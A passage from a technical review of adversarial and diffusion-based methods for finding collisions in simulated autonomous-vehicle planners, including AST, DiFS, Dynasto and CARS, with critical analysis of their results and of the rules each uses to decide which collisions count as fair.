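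Collisions are too rare to supply the training examples at the start, so the method approaches them gradually. For the truck, it worked as follows:

1. Draw 500 error sequences from the disturbance model, run them, and record the smallest distance between the vehicles in each rollout.
2. Keep the least safe 30%.
3. Train the diffusion model on these, with each sequence labelled by its distance.
4. Ask the model for 500 new sequences with smaller distances, run them, and train again on the least safe.

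The trained model then generated new sequences for evaluation.

### What the searches found

| Method | Rollouts | Rollouts with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

Each Monte Carlo rollout cost about 1.6 cents in cloud computing. If the true collision rate is below 0.15%, Monte Carlo testing would cost more than $10 per collision. The costs in the table exclude training. With training included, they rise to about 6 cents for AST and $2.25 for DiFS, still well below the Monte Carlo figure.

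DiFS has the higher log-probabilities, but these depend partly on the length of the rollout. Each is a sum over the steps up to the collision, and even ordinary errors lower it by about 2 per step on average at the distances in the earlier example. A collision 100 steps later would score about 200 lower, even if the noise were just as plausible at each step. The paper doesn't report how many steps the rollouts lasted, but AST's would have to be almost 700 steps longer to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely when all the collisions happen during the same manoeuvre.

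So AST, which is meant to find the most likely failure, probably found less likely failures than DiFS did. Longer training might have helped. AST's average log-probability rose from −4,506 over the 1,000 training rollouts to −2,870 afterwards, so the adversary had been learning to cause collisions with more plausible errors.

DiFS also had little training. If its model only reproduced the sequences it learned from, two rounds of keeping the closest 30% would bring it to the closest 9% of ordinary rollouts, and it would need at least six rounds to reach collisions with a probability below 0.15%. Requesting smaller distances than those in the training set lets the model get there in fewer rounds, which is presumably how it caused any collisions. Delecki and colleagues used up to ten rounds of 10,000 rollouts on the F-16 system, and 69% of the resulting sequences caused a failure.

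Computing time limits this kind of training, especially in simulators that also model cameras or lidar. In 2021, Koren and colleagues reduced it by first finding a collision in a fast, simplified simulator. They then trained the adversary in the detailed simulator from a point ten steps before the end of that rollout, and moved the starting point back each time the adversary caused a collision. This took 4.7% to 44% as many detailed simulation steps as a direct search. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a collision after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. It works best if failures in the detailed simulator also occur in the simple one, but often they may not. In *SimFusion* (2026), Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested a small version of the Autoware driving system, and their simple simulator caught only 11% of the failures that the detailed one found. They trained a classifier to predict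 when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only when it predicted agreement. Their search ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than a search in the detailed simulator alone and found about twice as many failures.

### Mode collapse

A search suffers from mode collapse when nearly all the failures it finds follow the same pattern. AST is prone to this because its reward favours one best failure and gives the adversary little incentive to try other ways of causing a collision once it has found one.

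Delecki and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated lunar lander. They ran two billion Monte Carlo rollouts to collect 1,000 real failures, then counted, for each method, how many of these resembled a failure the method had generated. AST made the lander fail in 91% of rollouts but covered only 3% of the real failures. DiFS made it fail in 67% of rollouts and covered 88% of the real failures.

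Nobody can make the same measurement for the truck yet, because Monte Carlo testing produced no collisions to compare with. Warner and colleagues report that DiFS found more diverse failures than AST, but its evaluation produced only nine collisions, too few to show how many kinds of failure the planner has.

### Recurring patterns in the noise

A list of 300 collisions, each with two errors at every time step, tells an engineer little about what went wrong. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to summarise them. PCA finds a few patterns that can be added in different amounts to approximate every sequence in a set:

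error sequence ≈ average sequence + a₁ · (pattern 1) + a₂ · (pattern 2) + a₃ · (pattern 3).

The patterns are the same for every collision, and only the amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃ differ. Each pattern has one value per time step, and in the truck study the largest values came just before the collision.

In the 300 AST collisions analysed, the errors across the road followed a consistent pattern, while the errors along the road varied much more. Three patterns explained only 40% of the variance in the errors along the road, though they would explain only about 7% if the errors at 100 time steps were independent and equally variable. Some of the remaining 60% is probably due to the randomness that soft actor-critic encourages.

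Warner and colleagues then grouped the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into an error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these sequences, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. An engineer could rerun three sequences instead of 300 on each new version of the planner. The clusters are weak evidence that the planner has three distinct faults, because they were found with K-means, which always returns as many groups as the analyst requests.

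Warner and colleagues also infer that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, because they vary more. The opposite seems at least as plausible. The disturbance model already makes errors along the road several times larger, and an error that has to be just right to cause a collision should look much the same in every collision. By that reasoning, the errors across the road matter more, because they are consistent. Warner and colleagues themselves say that a collision requires a bias to the left.

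If so, the sensor requirement could also limit how long the errors may lean the same way.

The eigenfailures also contain a shift to the right before the collision. Warner and colleagues consider this shift unnecessary and attribute it to AST maximising its reward. But when the noise is centred on zero, a shift in either direction lowers the log-probability, so it could increase the reward only by helping to cause the collision or making it happen sooner. The shift may therefore be behaviour that training hadn't yet removed.

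### Moving the cut-in by five metres

The AST adversary trained on one cut-in. Warner and colleagues tested whether it would work on others. Without further training, they ran it 100 times with the target cut-in distance increased by 5 metres and 100 times with it decreased by 5 metres. All 200 rollouts ended in a collision.

With 100 collisions out of 100, the tester can be 95% confident that the adversary succeeds in at least 97% of rollouts at each of these distances. A new search at each distance would have taken another 1,000 training rollouts, or almost nine hours. This adversary trained on only one initial condition, while Koren and Kochenderfer's network trained on the whole range, so in that respect the result goes beyond their original claim of generalisation.

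The test varied only one quantity, though, and tried only two new values. The paper doesn't give the original cut-in distance, so 5 metres could be a large change or a minor one. The test didn't vary the speed of either vehicle, how sharply the other vehicle cuts in, or the surrounding traffic. At the crosswalk, a shift of 2 metres was enough to change what kind of collision was most likely, and a test that only counts collisions could miss such a change.

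The most important omission is the likelihood of the errors in the shifted cut-ins. Warner and colleagues report log-probabilities only for the original one. An adversary that always made the other vehicle appear several metres to the left might cause a collision at any distance, but the errors would be so improbable that we would learn little about the planner. They also did not train a new adversary at either distance, which would have shown whether more probable errors could cause a collision there.

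The collision rates are also slightly odd, because the adversary did better at both new distances than at the one it had trained on. If it were still succeeding 94.6% of the time, the probability of 100 collisions in a row would be only 0.4%. The collisions were more severe, too. Perhaps the planner is weaker at those distances, or the adversary's errors are strong enough to work almost anywhere.

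Running the adversary 100 times at each of 13 distances, from 30 metres shorter to 30 metres longer, would take about a day and cost less than $30. If the tester also recorded the log-probabilities, the results would show at which distances the adversary stops working and how much less plausible it becomes before it does.

### Training a diffusion model on many starts

DiFS, as first published, also works from a fixed initial condition. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. In their test, a car with errors in its sensor readings crosses a four-way junction while another vehicle approaches from the north, south, east or west. They gave the diffusion model the other vehicle's starting position and velocity relative to the car. They drew new starting conditions for each round of training, much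 as Koren and Kochenderfer had done with their recurrent network.

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer first tried to train one model for all four directions, as they explain in their 2025 follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*. Collisions were much more common when the other vehicle came from the north, with an estimated probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ in Monte Carlo testing, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ from the south. Because the method keeps the rollouts that come closest to a collision, those from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures from the other directions.

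They trained a separate model for each direction instead. Each model covered a range of positions and speeds, so the method generalised within a direction. In the first of the two papers, the model for the south caused a collision in 21% of its rollouts, although failures in that direction were the rarest. Coverage of the real failures ranged from 43% for the west to 90% for the north.

The same problem could arise within a single direction, or in a truck test with many cut-in distances, if some starts are much more dangerous than others. A tester might avoid it by comparing each rollout only with others from similar starts when choosing which to keep. The problem wouldn't be visible in the published results, because they give one coverage figure per direction, with no breakdown by starting position or speed.

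### Which truck collisions were unavoidable

Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². Ten more rollouts were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

This test may classify a collision as unavoidable even when the planner could have prevented it by braking earlier, because the braking required rises steeply as the gap closes. A truck closing on another vehicle at 10 m/s needs to brake at 2 m/s² when the gap is 25 metres, but at 10 m/s² when it is 5 metres. If the truck does nothing during the two seconds in between, the collision becomes unavoidable, although gentle braking at the start would have prevented it. In the truck study, the required braking exceeded the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before the collision.

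The Monte Carlo rollouts also suggest that the cut-in itself was survivable, since the planner got through it 2,000 times with ordinary sensor errors. The errors and the planner's response to them, rather than the other vehicle's behaviour, probably made the four collisions unavoidable. Replaying each collision without the errors would help to confirm this. It would still be unclear whether any reasonable planner could have coped with the same errors. Warner and colleagues don't report how many of the AST collisions were unavoidable, although AST produced about 30 times as many collisions as DiFS.

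## Initial conditions searched after training, with unfair collisions excluded

The truck adversary could only distort what the truck perceived, but an adversary that drives another vehicle can simply ram the system under test. An engineer learns little from such collisions, because no driver could have prevented them.

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, illustrate the problem with a grid on which an adversary chases another agent. An adversary that could jump any distance would land on the other agent at once, so they limit its speed to one cell per step. Such limits remove impossible behaviour, but a real driver can swerve into the next lane without breaking any speed limit, so a tester also needs a rule for which collisions count. In the 2018 crosswalk test, the researchers decided this by hand.

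### Rewarding only improper driving

In 2019, Corso and colleagues added a rule of this kind to the AST reward. They took it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which calculates the minimum safe distance between two road users from their speeds, reaction time and braking ability. When the distance is too short both along and across the road, the car has to respond properly, usually by braking hard enough. A program can check whether it does so at every time step.

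With the new reward, a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. That fraction also replaces the distance term for rollouts that reach the horizon without a failure. (As printed, the formula raises the penalty when the fraction is higher, which would discourage the adversary from provoking bad driving. This is probably a sign error.)

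Corso and colleagues trained one adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most of the collisions. In one example, the pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it passes. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every collision rollout, and for more than a quarter of the rollout in most of them. In one example, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it.

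That car failed to stop because of errors in its sensor readings. RSS compares the car's braking with the pedestrian's true position, but the car only had a distorted reading of it. The rule therefore excludes collisions caused by reckless pedestrians but not those caused by implausible sensor errors, so someone still has to check how plausible the errors were.

They also tried a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found, in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. Each search returned 25 failures. With the ordinary reward, all 25 involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. With the bonus, 15 did, while in four the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and in six the second car followed the first too closely. The bonus reduced mode collapse and helped find some real faults, but it doesn't check who was to blame, and most of the failures were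 still unavoidable.

### Dynasto's rules for a valid collision

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines a validity rule with a separate search over initial conditions. The paper tests two controllers that drive a car on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. The adversary drives the only other car. At each of up to 40 steps, it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, which allows about 9 × 10²⁷ action sequences.

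A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary did one of the following:

- cut in ahead of the tested car at less than the safe distance;
- braked ahead of it in the same lane at less than the safe distance;
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

For a follower at speed v_f behind a leader at speed v_l, the safe distance along the road is

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2b) + v_f · t_r + d_min.

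Here b is the maximum deceleration of either car (5 m/s²), t_r is the follower's reaction time (0.2 seconds) and d_min is a minimum gap (5 metres). If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the first term is zero and the safe distance is 5 + 5 = 10 metres. If the adversary travels at 20 m/s instead, the tested car's braking distance is 22.5 metres longer than the adversary's, so the safe distance becomes 32.5 metres.

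A car at that speed covers ten metres in 0.4 seconds. That distance may be a reasonable standard for software, but the same formula gives 23.75 metres for a human-like reaction time of 0.75 seconds. A cut-in at 15 metres followed by hard braking is therefore valid under Dynasto's rules, even though a careful human might not avoid the collision.

The rules can also discard real faults. If the adversary cuts in too closely and the tested car recovers but then crashes because of an unrelated mistake, the collision still counts as invalid.

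The adversary receives 30 points for a valid collision and a small penalty for an invalid one. It also earns a small reward at each step when it is closer than the safe distance. To score well, it has to begin its lane change or braking from a fair distance and then get close. Unlike the AST reward, this reward has no term for likelihood, so a valid collision may still be very improbable.

Training was much less useful without a validity rule. An earlier adversary, which received the same reward for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that chose action sequences in advance. The adversary trained with the validity rule found more than either.

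### Searching for new starts

The initial conditions varied little during training. Both cars started at 25 m/s, with the adversary between 32 and 80 metres ahead. Each time the adversary caused a valid collision, Dynasto recorded the adversary's action at every step.

Dynasto then replays these recorded actions from new initial conditions, while the tested controller reacts as usual. A genetic algorithm chooses which recording to replay and each car's position, speed, heading, lane and target lane. It begins with 100 random combinations and ranks them by the adversary's reward. The search tries 1,000 combinations, while each recording alone has 16 million possible starts, given ten values for each position, speed and heading and two for each lane setting.

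Training takes another 3,000 rollouts, for a total of 4,000. (The paper calls these "steps" in one place and "test executions" in another. They are almost certainly rollouts, since 1,000 simulator steps would cover only 25 full-length rollouts, and the genetic algorithm needs 100 for its first generation.)

With the same total budget, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary did by training alone. Humeniuk and colleagues also report a figure of about 78% for one controller. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 200 failures per controller. They described each failure as a sequence of events, such as "adversary cuts in, adversary brakes, collision", and grouped similar sequences into about 12 failure modes per controller. In several of these modes, the tested car changes lane without enough room, and in another it fails to brake for a slowing car ahead.

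They also tried a joint search, in which the genetic algorithm chose the starts while the adversary was still training. Dynasto found about 20% more failure modes than the joint search. It also found 11% more failures with one controller and about 78% more with the other.

The genetic algorithm seems to matter less for variety, since replacing it with random starts did not significantly change the number of failure modes. For one controller, however, the genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random starts, and only the version with the genetic algorithm did significantly better than training alone.

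### Replaying actions and adapting them

Recorded actions, like the tree search's seeds at the crosswalk, don't adjust to a new start. In the grid example from 2019, the adversary traps the other agent in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. If the other agent instead starts in that corner and the adversary starts in the bottom right, the same five moves no longer catch it, but a policy that chooses moves based on both positions can keep pursuing it. Qin and colleagues add that the fixed sequence would almost certainly fail if the other agent could move two cells per step, so recorded actions may also stop working when the system under test changes.

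Dynasto keeps the recorded actions fixed and searches for initial conditions that suit them. For instance, if the gap between the cars is longer, the search can start the tested car at a higher speed so that it closes the extra distance before the adversary changes lane.

The size of the gain suggests how much training had missed. Say the adversary finds 100 valid failures in 4,000 rollouts of training. It found at most 100 in the first 3,000, so if Dynasto ends with 160 to 170, its 1,000 search rollouts must have added at least 60 to 70, compared with an average of 25 per 1,000 in training. Evidently, many failures lay outside the narrow range of initial conditions used in training, and more training within that range was a poor way to find them.

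The experiments replayed the trained policy's recorded actions from the new starts and did not run the policy itself, so they don't show whether it could generalise. The policy might have found even more failures than the replays did, or it might have been useless at speeds it had hardly seen. The joint search comes closest to testing this, but the policy was still learning during that search, which Humeniuk and colleagues found less stable and more sensitive to how it began.

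In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei had already tried a joint search for aircraft. An optimiser chose the minimum airspeed and the number of adversary aircraft, and a learned policy controlled those aircraft. At the best settings, an average of 7.0 of the 30 aircraft came into conflict, compared with 4.8 when both settings and actions were random. The optimiser repeatedly got stuck in local optima. For the learned policy alone, they also randomly changed which aircraft were adversaries during training, so that it couldn't memorise a fixed arrangement.

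An adversary that adapts to the situation may not be worth the extra computation. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared a learned adversary with the cross-entropy method, which tunes a prepared template. They ruled out ramming differently, by requiring the adversary to stay safe while making the other cars crash into one another. In a single lane, the template produced about 528 crashes per 1,000 simulations and the learned adversary produced 104. On a multi-lane highway, the learned adversary produced more, 155 against 118, but its simulations took more than three times as long, so the template still produced more crashes per hour.

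Dynasto's results come from one adversary and one tested car in a simulator without realistic sensors. The controllers were weak enough to fail in about 200 different ways within 4,000 rollouts. With a controller that rarely fails, training might record only one or two valid collisions, leaving little for the search to replay.

### CARS and the careful driver

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a method that trains an adversary on a wide range of recorded traffic and then reuses it without retraining. CARS bases blame on what the tested car could have done, whereas Dynasto bases it on how the adversary drove.

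After a collision, CARS replays the adversary's path exactly and replaces the tested planner with a model of a careful and competent driver. The collision is attributable to the planner if

(the planner collides) and (the careful driver, facing the same path, does not).

The main reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), comes from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and never steers away from the tested car's path. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with a Japanese driver model (CC-JP) and with RSS.

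The adversary is a diffusion model that was trained first on recorded driving, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for approaching and colliding with the tested car. At each step, a classifier scores how much of a threat each nearby vehicle poses, and control switches to another vehicle if that vehicle scores highest for five steps in a row. Control switched in 12% to 16% of rollouts.

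The reward that Xiao and colleagues report has no term for blame, although they describe the training as attribution-aware. They test for blame only after training. Most collisions still pass this test, perhaps because the adversary learned from ordinary traffic and drives gently. Its strongest acceleration or braking in a rollout averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 28.9 m/s² for a rule-based attacker in the same study.

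The table shows the percentage of collisions attributable to the planner under each reference driver. The first row is for the planner and urban dataset (nuScenes) used in training.

| Test | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban roads, original planner | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Urban roads, simpler version of the planner | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Urban roads, planner of a different design | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
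| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

The original planner had 408 collisions on the urban roads. In 73.8% of these cases all three reference drivers avoided the collision, and in 2.2% none of them did. The best earlier generator reached 44.8% under FSM, though that figure comes from only about 29 collisions.

### How far to trust the attribution

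Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower limit on the share of avoidable collisions, because a driver who could also steer might avoid more. But their method may count some collisions as avoidable when a careful driver could not have avoided them. They calculate the careful driver's speed by subtracting the careful driver's braking from the tested car's recorded speed. If the planner was already slowing at 3 m/s² and the model's careful driver would slow at 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², which is beyond the model's own limit.

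Keeping the adversary's path fixed also favours the careful driver. The adversary aimed at where the planner was going, so if the careful driver slows down, the adversary may pass in front. The comparison is fair if a real driver in the adversary's place would have carried on regardless, but an adversary that kept adjusting might have hit the careful driver too.

Other methods require only that the collision could be avoided. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) introduced STRIVE, which treats a collision as useful if an optimiser can find a path that avoids it. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a rule-based expert with perfect perception to decide whether a scenario is solvable. Both can include collisions that the tested car could not reasonably have avoided, because it has imperfect perception and no advance information about the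 other driver's actions. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, only 7.3% of STRIVE's collisions were attributable under FSM.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first generate an attack against a car that hasn't reacted. They then generate the car's response, which may use information about the attacker only from the moment the attack begins, so it doesn't rely on hindsight. In one example, the car avoids a cut-in by braking at 2.8 m/s². The response shows that the scenario is fair, and a planner can also learn from it.

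The share of collisions attributable to the tested system depends on that system as well as the adversary. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports that 40% of its collisions were avoidable with a driving simulator's standard autopilot, and 84% with a learned controller in the same set-up. Its test for avoidability is lenient, because the car only needs enough room to swerve or stop at one sampled moment before the collision. A poor driver has more avoidable collisions, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean a fairer adversary.

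The low share on the roundabout has at least two possible causes. Vehicles there often approach from the side, and a careful driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid them. The adversary also drove less realistically, exceeding the physical limits in 2.3% of time steps, compared with 0.04% on the urban roads. Testing with a reference driver that could also steer would help separate these causes.

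CARS has been tested only with vehicles, and it controls one adversary at a time. Its percentages are shares of the collisions that occurred, so they don't show how often the adversary caused a collision on a new road.

### Searching again or training more widely

Dynasto uses its extra rollouts to find a varied set of failures for one controller. If the controller changes, the tester may need new recordings as well as a new search. CARS first requires recorded traffic and a larger model, but a tester can then try a new scene or planner without retraining the adversary. The tester still has to check who was to blame for each collision, and on the roundabout this check rejected more than four in ten collisions.

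The published figures don't show which method is more efficient, because the two studies used different simulators, tested systems and definitions of a fair collision. For a developer who releases a new planner every week, CARS looks more practical, as long as the adversary keeps causing attributable collisions as the planner improves. Dynasto's search is better suited to examining one version closely, especially if the simulator is fast.

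A tester could also let a genetic algorithm choose the starts for a trained policy that adapts as it drives. Running that policy and the recorded actions from the same starts would show how much adapting helps. As with the truck's cut-ins, the tester would have to count only the fair collisions.
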